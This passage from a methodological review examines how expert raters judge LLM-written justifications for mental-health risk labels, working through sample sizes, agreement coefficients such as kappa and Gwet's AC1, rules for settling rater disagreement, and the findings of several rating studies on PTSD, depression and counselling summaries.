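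Researchers can also lose the hard cases after the rating. *MentalHospital* (2026), which tests an automatic judge of simulated psychiatric encounters, had three experts rate each sample and kept only the samples on which all three agreed. This gives a cleaner standard but removes the borderline cases, where a judge is most likely to fail.

### What a sample can show

Suppose raters check 50 randomly chosen justifications and find no hallucinations. The true rate could still be well above zero. If a fraction p of all the model's justifications contain a hallucination, the chance of finding none in n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

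p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Justifications checked, none with a hallucination | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest samples. The table assumes that raters catch every hallucination. If they catch only four out of five, the limit for 50 justifications rises from 5.8% to 7.3%.

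Hallucination rates can be low, at least for chatbots. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports hallucinations in 1.97% of more than 4,000 chatbot replies about mental health and omissions in 3.68%. At that hallucination rate, a random sample of 50 replies has a 37% chance of containing no hallucinations, while a sample of 300 has a less than 1% chance.

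Counting claims instead of justifications makes a sample look larger than it is. Kaliosis and colleagues' raters checked 359 claims, but these came from only 50 texts, and errors in the same text tend to occur together. A model that misreads "I'm not planning anything" may claim that the writer has a plan, intends to act on it and needs urgent help, so one misreading would count as three false claims.

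The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of claims per text and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same text. Here m is 359/50, or about 7.2. If ρ is 0.2, an assumed value that doesn't come from the study, the design effect is about 2.2, so the 359 claims carry as much information as about 160 independent ones. If a tenth of the claims were wrong, the margin of error would be about 4.6 percentage points, rather than the 3.1 it would be if all 359 claims were independent.

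Adding texts is therefore better than adding claims to each text. With the same ρ, doubling the number of texts would double the effective sample to about 320, while doubling the number of claims in each text would raise it only to about 195.

Adding raters increases the number of ratings but not the number of texts. Jafari and colleagues collected 8,640 ratings, but these came from three people using eight scales to rate 360 replies, which four models wrote in response to the same 90 prompts. The ratings therefore provide a lot of evidence about those 90 situations and much less about any others.

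### Private and distressing text

A larger sample exposes more people's private distress to more raters. Jafari and colleagues avoided this privacy problem by writing all the prompts themselves, with psychiatrists supervising how severe each one should be, but these prompts may be tidier than what people in distress write. Kaliosis and colleagues used real interviews with responders to the attack on the World Trade Center. The participants gave informed consent, and an ethics board approved the study. The data are not public, although other researchers can request an anonymised version. Restricting access protects the participants but makes it harder for outsiders to check the ratings.

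A justification needs the same protection as its source text, because it may repeat the most private parts. This applies both when researchers publish it and when they send it to a commercial LLM to be split into claims.

Researchers have published less about the strain on raters. The plan for PIFU includes informed consent from the clinicians and review by an ethics board, and *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis* opens with a warning about depressive content, but neither precaution measures distress or fatigue. The workload can be heavy. Each psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study gave 2,880 scores, many of them for replies about suicide, self-harm or psychosis. At five minutes for each of the 360 replies, that would take 30 hours. Under the PIFU plan, each clinician would give 600 scores and, at 100 words per explanation, write as many as 20,000 words of comments. Tired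 raters are likely to skim, and can then easily miss a false detail in a fluent justification.

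## What is done when raters disagree?

Even careful raters sometimes disagree about whether a phrase such as "feels like a burden" is a fair paraphrase or an unsupported addition. Researchers then have to measure the disagreement and decide which rating counts. The same ratings can look reliable or unreliable depending on the measure, and the rule for settling disagreements can triple the measured hallucination rate.

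### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items that raters put in the same category. With more than two raters, it can mean either the share on which all of them agree or the average agreement between pairs. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had three clinicians judge each of 90 simulated chatbot conversations on five aspects of safety. All three gave the same rating in 75% of the 450 cases, while the average agreement between pairs was 83%. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, note that averaging over pairs is the most common method, but researchers still need to report which method they used.

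Some agreement is luck. If two raters each marked 90% of claims as correct without reading them, they would still agree on 82%. An agreement coefficient tries to correct for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected if the raters judged independently but used each category as often as they did. If the two raters flag shares p₁ and p₂ of the claims, then e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

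Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different correction:

AC1 = (a − g) / (1 − g), with g = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the average of p₁ and p₂. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that raters guess on only some items and that a guess has an even chance of producing agreement. Guessing by coin toss would put about half the items in each category, so Gwet treats a lopsided split as a sign that raters seldom guessed. The estimated probability of guessing is 4p(1 − p), and half of that is g.

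Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the usual estimate of r, the reliability in the formula for averaging raters' scores. One version of the ICC falls if a rater is always a point stricter than the others, but the "consistency" version does not.

| Measure | Kind of rating it suits |
|---|---|
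| Percentage agreement | Any categories, but only alongside other figures |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters and unordered categories, such as "supported" and "not supported"; a weighted version exists for ordered ones |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, categories or scores, even with some ratings missing |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, such as 1 to 5, especially if researchers will average them |
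| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more raters and unordered categories; often chosen when one category is rare, though its use is disputed |

A study may need more than one measure of agreement. *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV*, a study of risk assessment in Dutch secure youth care, used intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) for total scores and final risk judgements, and Gwet's coefficient for yes/no items about the young people's histories.

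### When the fault is rare

Suppose two raters check 100 claims for hallucinations. They both flag the same 3 claims. Rater 1 alone flags another 4, Rater 2 alone flags another 3, and neither flags the remaining 90. They agree on 93 claims, so a = 0.93.

Rater 1 flagged 7% of the claims and Rater 2 flagged 6%. For kappa, e = 0.07 × 0.06 + 0.93 × 0.94 = 0.8784, so

κ = (0.93 − 0.8784) / (1 − 0.8784) = 0.42.

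For AC1, p = 0.065 and g = 2 × 0.065 × 0.935 = 0.1216, so

AC1 = (0.93 − 0.1216) / (1 − 0.1216) = 0.92.

The next table compares this case with one in which the raters disagree on the same number of claims but hallucinations are common. Positive agreement is the number of claims that both raters flagged, divided by the average number each flagged. Negative agreement is the same calculation for the claims they didn't flag.

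| | Rare fault | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 3 | 46 |
| Only Rater 1 flags | 4 | 4 |
| Only Rater 2 flags | 3 | 3 |
| Neither flags | 90 | 47 |
| Percentage agreement | 93% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Positive agreement | 46% | 93% |
| Negative agreement | 96% | 93% |

Kappa and AC1 diverge only when the fault is rare. Two raters who seldom flag anything will agree on most claims whether or not they notice the same faults. Kappa therefore compares the observed agreement of 93% with 88% expected by chance, which leaves little room for the raters to show real agreement, while AC1 compares it with a chance level of 12%.

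Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to that lower figure. They point out that g equals the probability that two independent raters with the same flagging rate would disagree, and they find it counterintuitive to compare observed agreement with expected disagreement. If the raters had picked their 7 and 6 claims at random, they would on average have agreed on about 88 of the 100. Kappa would then be 0, but AC1 would still be 0.86, so most of the 0.92 comes from the rarity of the fault.

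Gwet's example can also be read as evidence against AC1. Two raters classify 125 people and agree that 118 belong in the "plus" category. Of the other seven, one rater puts two in "minus" and the other rater puts the remaining five there. The raters agree on 94% of the people, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly below zero. Gwet considers this a paradox; AC1 for the same data is 0.94. But if "minus" meant "hallucination", a value near zero would seem fair, because the raters would have reported seven hallucinations between them without agreeing on any.

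However, kappa usually falls when a model hallucinates less, even if the same raters judge it with the same skill. Kappa is also unstable when it depends on so few flagged claims. If Rater 2 had flagged one more of the claims that Rater 1 flagged, kappa would have risen from 0.42 to 0.54.

The gap between the coefficients also occurs in real data. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.57 and an AC1 of 0.76. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* reports 91% agreement between a rater and a senior colleague, with a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.89. On Landis and Koch's popular scale, this last agreement would be "substantial" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Landis and Koch devised their labels for kappa, however, and Vach and Gerke argue against applying them to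 AC1.

Positive agreement is easier to interpret than either coefficient. In the invented case, when one rater flags a claim, the other also flags it slightly less than half the time. The results were more extreme in *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, where positive agreement averaged 0.25 and negative agreement 0.97. The clinicians nearly always agreed that a finding was absent but rarely agreed that it was present.

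A paper on hallucination should therefore report the four counts, so that readers can calculate every figure in the table. It should also give positive and negative agreement, name the coefficient it uses and add a confidence interval. For the kappa of 0.42, a standard formula gives a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.78, so 100 claims are hardly enough to distinguish poor raters from good ones. To allow for errors that cluster in the same text, researchers can compute the interval by repeatedly resampling whole justifications instead of single claims, as Bentley and colleagues did with conversations.

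### Turning several ratings into one

The two raters in the invented case could correctly report a hallucination rate of 3% if both must flag a claim, or 10% if one flag is enough. The choice of rule also changes the rate in the PTSD study, though by less. Kaliosis and colleagues report that 11.4% of the model's inferences were incorrect by majority vote, but that at least one rater faulted 18.9%.

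With three raters, the effect of a rule for resolving disagreement depends on how often the raters miss hallucinations and how often they flag sound claims. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are hallucinations, a true rate of 5%, and each rater independently catches 60% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 2% of the sound claims.

| Rule for counting a hallucination | Hallucinations found, out of 500 | False alarms | Reported rate |
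|---|---|---|---|
| One rater working alone | 300 | 190 | 4.9% |
| Any of three raters flags it | 468 | 559 | 10.3% |
| At least two of three flag it | 324 | 11 | 3.4% |
| All three flag it | 108 | 0 | 1.1% |

The single rater's hallucination rate is almost exactly right only because the 200 missed hallucinations and 190 false alarms nearly cancel out. A developer who tried to fix the 490 flagged claims would find nothing wrong with more than a third of them.

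A majority vote removes nearly all the false alarms but also discards errors that only one careful rater noticed. It loses more of the subtle errors. If each rater independently has a 20% chance of spotting a subtle hallucination, a single rater finds 20% of them, a majority vote among three finds about 10%, and counting anything flagged by any of the three finds about 49%. A majority vote finds more errors than a single rater only when each rater has a better than even chance of noticing them. Adding two raters and taking a vote can therefore make a study worse at detecting the errors that most need an expert.

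It seems best to recheck every claim that any rater flags. Someone compares the claim with the post and records which words support or contradict it. This keeps the errors that a careful reader catches and should remove most of the false alarms. In the table's example, raters would recheck about 1,030 claims instead of all 10,000.

For scores on a scale, researchers often take the median, the middle score. If three raters give a justification 3, 3 and 0 for reliability, the median is 3 and the mean is 2. The 0 may come from the only person who noticed an invented suicide attempt, but it doesn't affect the median. It lowers the mean, but a reader could think a 2 reflects a minor error. With three raters, the median matches the majority vote unless all three scores differ, and in that case the assessors for *MLlm-DR* fell back on the median.

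When raters discuss a disagreement until they reach consensus, the rater who gave a score of 0 can show the others a sentence they missed. But a confident or senior rater can also talk the others out of a correct rating. Raters should therefore record their scores before the discussion, and researchers should calculate agreement from those scores, because agreement afterwards mostly reflects the effect of the discussion.

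Another option is to let a senior adjudicator decide. Bentley and colleagues compared this with voting by treating the psychologist in each group of three clinicians as the expert. The clinicians split two to one in 113 cases. The psychologist disagreed with the other two in only 7 of these, compared with about 38 if each clinician had been equally likely to dissent, so using the psychologist's rating instead of the vote would have changed only 7 of the 450 results. The choice between the two methods made little difference in that team, but all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental-health company that also employs Bentley and colleagues. An adjudicator with different training might have overruled the others more often.

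Researchers can also keep all the ratings. They might report that both raters flagged 3% of the claims and at least one flagged 10%, and publish each rater's scores. This is the least convenient option for ranking models by a single number, but Jafari and colleagues favour it for questions on which experts hold different views of good care.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

In Jafari and colleagues' study, psychiatrists rated replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to people describing mental-health problems. They used eight scales, each running from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The replies were not justifications for risk labels, but the study is still the fullest account of why experts disagree about LLM text in this field.

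| Scale | ICC, one rater | Krippendorff's alpha | Average from A | Average from B | Average from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | −0.01 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.00 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.20 | −0.02 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
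| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.27 | 0.13 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All scales together | 0.27 | 0.15 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

Jafari and colleagues treat an ICC below 0.40 as poor and an alpha below 0.67 as too low to support conclusions, and every scale falls well below both thresholds.

These coefficients are low partly because the replies were similar in quality. Most of the average scores lie between 3.5 and 4.8, so the psychiatrists saw few terrible replies. An ICC falls when the rated texts are much alike, just as kappa falls when faults are rare, and the same three psychiatrists might have had a higher ICC on a set with more dangerous replies. But this can't be the whole explanation, because any two psychiatrists gave the same score only 32% to 38% of the time.

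The raters disagreed more about some subjects than others. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores for a reply lay, on average, from their mean. The distance was 0.60 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for those about ADHD. They describe suicide and self-harm as the area of greatest disagreement, although in their figures the distance was very slightly larger for replies about psychotic hallucinations, such as hearing voices. The pattern is worrying either way, but the gap of 0.14 points between suicide and ADHD is modest on a five-point scale, and its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.26.

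After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three approaches:

- Expert A looked first for direct harm. A reply that avoided it could score well even if it was of limited therapeutic use.
- Expert B asked whether the reply would lead someone to seek help. B thought a safe reply could fail by being so cold that the person closed the chat.
- Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see, and wanted it to be explicit about its limits.

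These differences are clearest on the boundaries scale. Expert C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4, which is too consistent to be the result of carelessness.

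Jafari and colleagues conclude that adjudication can't resolve such differences. They argue that longer training might only teach the psychiatrists to conform, and that forcing agreement on boundaries would make A or C give up a defensible view of what an AI should do. Adjudication also assumes that there is a right answer to find, but as Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response."

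The case that differing clinical frameworks explain the disagreement is strong for boundaries but weaker for the study as a whole. Only one psychiatrist represented each framework, so the data can't separate the framework's influence from that person's habits. The psychiatrists were interviewed after they had rated the replies, and they may have given tidier reasons than the ones they acted on. None of them rated the same reply twice, so the study can't show how often they would have disagreed with themselves.

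Part of the argument also seems to rest on a misreading of the harm scales. Jafari and colleagues present Expert C as consistently the most critical rater, strictest on quality and most worried about harm, because C gave the highest harm scores. But a 5 on those scales means that the rater foresees no harm, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 mean that C considered the replies safer than A or B did. C could still have held strict views about disclaimers, but these scores don't fit the paper's description of a uniformly severe rater.

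### Could better guidelines bring raters together?

The instructions for the boundaries scale left room for psychiatrists A and C to differ. A score of 2 was for a reply that has no disclaimer and "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role. A reply that sensibly recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits neither description, so each psychiatrist had to score such replies according to their own views. One more line of instructions might have prevented much of the disagreement.

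Bentley and colleagues' study suggests that such rules help. Their guidelines specify that a chatbot's failure to tell or remind users that it is an AI is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm. Clinicians answered 30 specific items, and the worst fault they found on each aspect of safety determined the rating for that aspect. They trained beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the three psychiatrists.

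That comparison is not a fair test of guidelines, because almost everything else differed too. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians chose between four categories and used all of them often, which makes a high alpha easier to reach than when most scores cluster near 4. The clinicians also shared an employer, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a common culture and common rules for managing risk may have inflated agreement. Even so, a single item could move a rating from one extreme to the other, and when two clinicians disagreed, the most frequent combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other.

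Guidelines can also make ratings agree without resolving the underlying dispute about values. Expert C could follow a rule that treats a missing disclaimer as a small fault while still believing it is a serious one. The ratings would then agree because whoever wrote the rule had made the decision. This is often acceptable, and readers can at least see the rule and object to it, whereas an average of 2 and 4 hides the dispute. But a high alpha would show only that the raters had applied the rule consistently, and the rule could still be wrong.

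To test the wording directly, researchers could rewrite the boundaries scale and have the same psychiatrists rate the replies again. If their scores converged, unclear wording had caused much of the disagreement. Recruiting several psychiatrists with each outlook would show whether those who share an outlook agree with one another.

How to handle disagreement about justifications depends on the kind of claim in dispute. If raters disagree about whether the writer of the invented post described a plan, they can reread "I'm not planning anything" and see that justification A is wrong, whatever their clinical views. Written rules can also settle recurring questions of wording, such as whether "insomnia" is a fair paraphrase of several weeks of bad sleep. It is harder to write rules for how much clinical weight a piece of evidence deserves. One psychiatrist may find the denial of a plan reassuring,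 while another gives it little weight because people in danger sometimes conceal their plans. Their lists of relevant evidence would then differ, and it is better to report coverage against each list than to average the two scores, which would hide the reason they differ.

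## What have expert ratings found?

In the PTSD study by Kaliosis and colleagues, raters judged invented details and wrong conclusions separately. They found that the model seldom invented details about patients, but it drew a wrong conclusion in about one claim in nine.

### Fifty PTSD interviews, claim by claim

The patients answered on-screen questions aloud for an average of seven and a half minutes. Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from 2024, estimated the severity of each patient's PTSD from the transcripts and wrote a justification for each estimate. Three trained graduate students judged the same 359 claims from the justifications for 50 interviews.

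By majority vote, the raters judged that 88.9% of the claims described something the patient had directly mentioned, 6.4% were reasonable inferences, and 3.6% had no support. They reached no majority on the remaining 1.1%. When asked whether the model's inference was correct, the majority said no for 11.4% of the claims.

These percentages correspond to 13 unsupported claims and 41 wrong inferences. Even if all 13 unsupported claims were also wrong inferences, that leaves 28 wrong inferences that the majority did not call unsupported. The model therefore misread real evidence about twice as often as it invented something, if not more, so a check for invented facts alone would have missed most of the errors.

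The raters often flagged different claims. Of all the claims, 9.2% were called unsupported by at least one rater, and 18.9% were called wrongly inferred by at least one. Kaliosis and colleagues don't report how many raters flagged each claim, but their agreement figures are enough to work it out. The breakdown below reproduces their Krippendorff's alpha exactly for unsupported claims and closely for wrong inferences.

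| | Unsupported claims | Wrong inferences (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| One rater flagged it | 20 | 27 |
| Two raters flagged it | 8 | 22 |
| All three flagged it | 5 | 19 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.424 | 0.575 |
| Average agreement between pairs | 94.8% | 90.9% |
| Positive agreement | 45% | 62% |

Of the 33 claims that at least one rater flagged as unsupported, all three raters flagged only 5. When one rater flagged a claim, the chance that a particular other rater also flagged it was less than half. Kaliosis and colleagues describe their alphas as "moderate to substantial", but both are only moderate on Landis and Koch's scale. The 20 claims that a single rater flagged could be false alarms or errors that the other two missed. Nobody can tell which without rechecking them against the transcripts, so the true rate of unsupported claims could be higher or lower than 3.6%.

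Raters agreed more on wrong inferences, which is a little surprising, since judging an inference seems to need more expertise than checking whether a patient said something. One possible reason is that distinguishing "inferred" from "not supported" also takes judgement.

On the question about over- or underestimated severity, which Kaliosis and colleagues dropped, alpha was only 0.038.

Judging claims one at a time can't reveal what a justification leaves out. A reliable question about severity might have revealed some of these omissions, since leaving out a patient's nightmares, for instance, makes the patient seem less ill.

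Well-supported claims also don't guarantee a good risk label. When Llama-3.1-70B had the same background about the study and gave each patient a single severity score, those scores correlated at only 0.47 with the patients' own questionnaire scores. They were off by an average of 9.7 points on a scale from 17 to 85.

The transcripts are another possible source of error. Kaliosis and colleagues produced them with speech-recognition software, which they warn can drop a "not" or insert words that nobody said. If the software turned "I don't have nightmares" into "I have nightmares", a justification that repeated the mistake would count as fully supported.

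### From claims to whole justifications

A rate of 3.6% sounds low, but a clinician reads a whole justification, and each one contained about seven claims. If a fraction p of claims are unsupported and errors occur independently, the share of justifications with at least one unsupported claim is

1 − (1 − p)^m,

where m is the number of claims in each. With p = 0.036 and m = 7.2, this gives about 23%, or nearly one justification in four.

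But errors tend to cluster in the same text, so the same number of errors can affect fewer justifications. The 13 unsupported claims would affect 13 of the 50 justifications (26%) if each occurred in a different one, but only about 7 (14%) if they came in pairs.

| What counts as a fault | Share of claims | Share of justifications if errors are independent | Highest possible share of the 50 justifications |
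|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported, by majority | 3.6% | 23% | 26% |
| Unsupported, according to any rater | 9.2% | 50% | 66% |
| Wrong inference, by majority | 11.4% | 58% | 82% |
| Wrong inference, according to any rater | 18.9% | 78% | 100% |

Kaliosis and colleagues report error rates only for claims, so the share of justifications that contain errors is unknown, though they could easily calculate it from their data. The rates also give trivial errors the same weight as serious ones.

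### Do better training justifications help?

Song and colleagues tested whether training a small model on better examples improves its justifications and its detection of depression. They used a form of distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a large "teacher" model. For each Reddit post with a depression label, the teacher wrote ten justifications. GPT-4o scored each justification from 1 to 10 by how well it matched the post and a list of DSM-5 symptoms, and the student trained only on the highest-scoring one.

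Two experts in clinical psychology then rated 30 justifications from each of nine models on three scales, each from 0 to 3. In the table, "unfiltered" means that the student learned from teacher justifications that had not gone through the selection step. GPT-3.5 was the teacher in every case.

| Student model | Training justifications | Consistency | Reliability | Professionality | Detection accuracy |
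|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | None | 1.88 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 59.2% |
| | Unfiltered | 2.41 | 2.25 | 1.96 | 84.4% |
| | Filtered | 2.81 | 2.69 | 2.44 | 85.4% |
| Llama-3.1 | None | 2.15 | 1.93 | 1.70 | 75.8% |
| | Unfiltered | 2.32 | 2.22 | 1.85 | 80.5% |
| | Filtered | 2.54 | 2.62 | 2.55 | 81.4% |
| Mistral | None | 1.97 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 70.5% |
| | Unfiltered | 2.33 | 2.27 | 1.97 | 83.0% |
| | Filtered | 2.79 | 2.66 | 2.73 | 83.6% |

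Filtering raised every score. Reliability, which combines accuracy and freedom from hallucination, rose by about 0.4 for all three student models. Professionality, which mostly measures coverage, rose by 0.5 to 0.8. Some of that gain comes from the method itself, because GPT-4o selected justifications that matched the DSM-5 criteria, which the experts also used to judge professionality.

GPT-4o's instructions didn't tell it to deduct points for invented symptoms, and a justification that invented one might even have matched the checklist better. The experts still rated the filtered students more reliable, though their scores don't show whether the students invented less, reasoned better or both.

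The two experts' ratings were reasonably consistent. Song and colleagues converted the scores to ranks and reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.69, which is the reliability of the two experts' average. The formula for averaging raters implies a reliability of about 0.53 for a single expert.

Although the justifications clearly improved, filtering improved detection by less than one percentage point for these three students, or about 15 to 26 more correct answers on 2,696 test posts. Song and colleagues tested 27 combinations of three teachers, three students and three prompt styles, and accuracy rose in 26 of them. In one it rose from 82.27% to 90.95%, and in another only from 90.62% to 90.69%. They write that accuracy rose in all 27, but in their table one fell from 80.53% to 79.86%.

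The better reasons may not have caused these gains. The teacher model wasn't given the true label. It answered "yes" or "no" to whether the writer was depressed and explained its answer, and the student model was trained on both. Only posts with a depression label went through the selection step, so "yes" was always the correct answer for those posts. A justification for "no" has few symptoms to cite and would probably get a low score from GPT-4o, so the filter may have removed wrong labels from the training data along with weak reasons. Song and colleagues also trained students on the lowest-scoring justifications, which often gave the worst accuracy, but that result fits both explanations. Choosing only among justifications with the correct label would help separate the two.

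An example in the paper also shows how hard it can be for readers to check a justification. A student model trained on unfiltered justifications generated one that cites a "sinking feeling of dreadful awfulness and revolting grossness". The post printed above it, about a breakup and a disappointed family, contains nothing like that phrase. This looks like a hallucination, but Song and colleagues paraphrased the posts in their examples to protect the writers' privacy, so the phrase might have been in the original post.

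### Models trained on answers that came with the label

MentaLLaMA is now mainly of historical interest, but later work followed its method of producing training data. In 2023, Yang and colleagues gave ChatGPT each post with its true label and a few expert-written explanations, and asked for an explanation in the same style. Three PhD students in quantitative psychology rated 200 of ChatGPT's explanations. Most scored above 2.5 out of 3 for consistency and above 2 for reliability.

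Those scores measure how well ChatGPT could justify a label it had been given. They don't show how good its justifications would be if a clinic used it to assess new posts, where it would have to find the label itself. When ChatGPT did that without examples, its weighted F1 score on the ten test sets ranged from 33% to 82%.

MentaLLaMA itself did have to predict the label. In the same kind of rating, 200 outputs from its largest version averaged above 2.2 on every scale. They were about as consistent and reliable as ChatGPT's but clearly worse in professionality, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the model's lack of specialist knowledge.

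*MentalGLM Series* (Zhai, Bai and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote the training explanations, again with the true labels in the prompt, and a Chinese model with 9 billion parameters learned from them. Two PhD students in psychology rated 100 explanations from GPT-4 and 100 from the finished model, MentalGLM-chat.

| Average score, 0–3 | GPT-4, with the true label | MentalGLM-chat, predicting the label |
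|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 2.53 | 2.73 |
| Reliability | 2.30 | 2.57 |
| Professionality | 2.03 | 1.92 |

The smaller student model scored higher than its teacher, GPT-4, on consistency and reliability, even though GPT-4 had been given the answers. Part of the reason may be that experts corrected errors in GPT-4's explanations before the student was trained on them. The two sets of explanations were also separate random samples, so one may have covered easier posts.

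Zhai and colleagues rewrote the "professionality" scale around cognitive behavioural therapy. An explanation needs sound psychological theory and a good analysis of emotions and behaviour to get full marks. A low score could mean that the explanation left out evidence or that it used the theory clumsily.

Only 14 of the 100 MentalGLM-chat explanations were about suicide risk. Of the rest, 36 were about cognitive distortions and 50 were about cognitive pathways, a task in which the model sorts sentences into 4 broad and 19 narrow categories. The high reliability score therefore provides little evidence about explanations of suicide risk. Even if the raters had found no hallucinations in those 14 explanations, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 19%.

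Experts also gave high ratings to explanations for wrong labels. On the narrow categories, only 48% of MentalGLM-chat's labels matched the human annotators'. If the rated sample was typical, about 25 of the 100 explanations supported a wrong narrow category. If all of those had scored 0 for reliability, the average would have been at most 2.25, but it was 2.57. An explanation can describe a post accurately and still support the wrong category. Zhai and colleagues don't report separate scores for right and wrong labels.

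One example from Zhai and colleagues is a post by someone who writes that everyone who loves them will leave, that even a dog would find them tiring, and that they feel they are going to die. MentalGLM correctly labels this as the "fortune teller error", which means predicting a bad future without good reason. Its explanation adds that the writer expects to grow old and die alone, but the post doesn't mention growing old. Zhai and colleagues present the explanation as more accurate and thorough than GPT-4's. Some raters might accept the added detail as a fair inference, but a strict rater would flag it.

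### Two sets of depression interviews

*MLlm-DR* scores individual symptoms of depression, such as poor sleep, from recorded interviews and writes a reason for each score. It too was trained on explanations that a larger model had written with the true score in its prompt. Three assessors rated 100 randomly chosen examples on a three-point scale, and the majority vote decided each rating.

| Rating | CMDC (Chinese interviews) | E-DAIC-WOZ (English interviews) |
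|---|---|---|
| 3: fully agree | 77% | 64% |
| 2: reasonable | 14% | 19% |
| 1: disagree | 9% | 17% |

The assessors rejected rationales for the English interviews at almost twice the rate of those for the Chinese interviews. The design of the interviews may matter more than their language. In the Chinese dataset, particular questions match particular symptoms, so the system looks at an excerpt of about a minute. The English interviews are open-ended and average 20 minutes, so the system has to search the whole conversation for evidence about each symptom.

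The assessors found the English interviews harder too. Their own estimates of depression scores differed from the patients' questionnaire scores by an average of 3.94 points, compared with 2.21 for the Chinese interviews. The system did slightly better on the English interviews, with an average error of 3.41. The assessors' errors make their ratings harder to interpret. "Fully agree" meant that the assessor would have made the same assessment, so some of the rationales they rejected may have supported the right score.

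Chance may also explain part of the gap. It isn't clear from the paper whether the assessors rated 100 rationales in total or 100 from each dataset. If they rated 100 from each, a 95% interval for the 13-point difference in full agreement runs from about half a point to 26 points. The interval would be wider and include zero if they rated fewer.

Because the assessors used only one scale, neither the 9% nor the 17% is a hallucination rate.

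### An early hallucination rating for session summaries

In 2024, Adhikary and colleagues had clinicians rate hallucination separately, but in summaries of counselling sessions, not justifications for risk labels. Two of the five raters were clinical psychologists, and the other three were psychiatrists and medical practitioners. All had more than ten years of therapeutic experience. They judged three models' summaries of 39 sessions, which were transcribed from public videos.

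The clinicians on average marked 11.0% of Mistral's summaries as having too much hallucination, compared with 7.7% for MentaLLaMA and 5.1% for MentalBART. Yet Mistral, the only model without special training on mental-health text, came first or equal first on all six other qualities they rated, including ethics and practical usefulness. With 39 sessions, 11.0% is only about four summaries for each rater, so the models' order on hallucination could be due to chance. But the result shows that a model can get the best overall ratings without having the fewest serious hallucinations, and a study that asked only for an overall impression would have missed this.

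Omissions may have been the greater danger. Adhikary and colleagues report that the summaries left out important negative findings, such as a client having no history of suicide risk or drug use. At least one summary missed a suicide risk. They had no scale for coverage, so they don't give a rate for these omissions.

### What can be compared

The figures in the table below come from different kinds of rating and can't be ranked.

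| Study | Text rated | Raters | Result closest to a hallucination rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaliosis and colleagues | Claims about PTSD interviews | 3 graduate students | 3.6% unsupported by majority, 9.2% according to any rater |
| Song and colleagues | Justifications for depression labels on Reddit posts | 2 psychology experts | Reliability of 2.62 to 2.69 out of 3 after filtering |
| Zhai and colleagues | Explanations for Weibo posts | 2 psychology PhD students | Reliability of 2.57 out of 3 |
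| Yang and colleagues | Explanations for English-language posts and text messages | 3 psychology PhD students | Average reliability above 2.2 out of 3 |
| *MLlm-DR* | Rationales for depression interviews | 3 assessors | 9% and 17% not acceptable, for any reason |
| Adhikary and colleagues | Summaries of counselling sessions | 5 clinicians | 5% to 11% with too much hallucination |

Comparisons within a study are the safest. The same two experts rated Song and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered student models on the same scales, so the 0.4 improvement in reliability probably isn't just a difference between raters. The PTSD study's two rates are also comparable because the same people judged the same claims.

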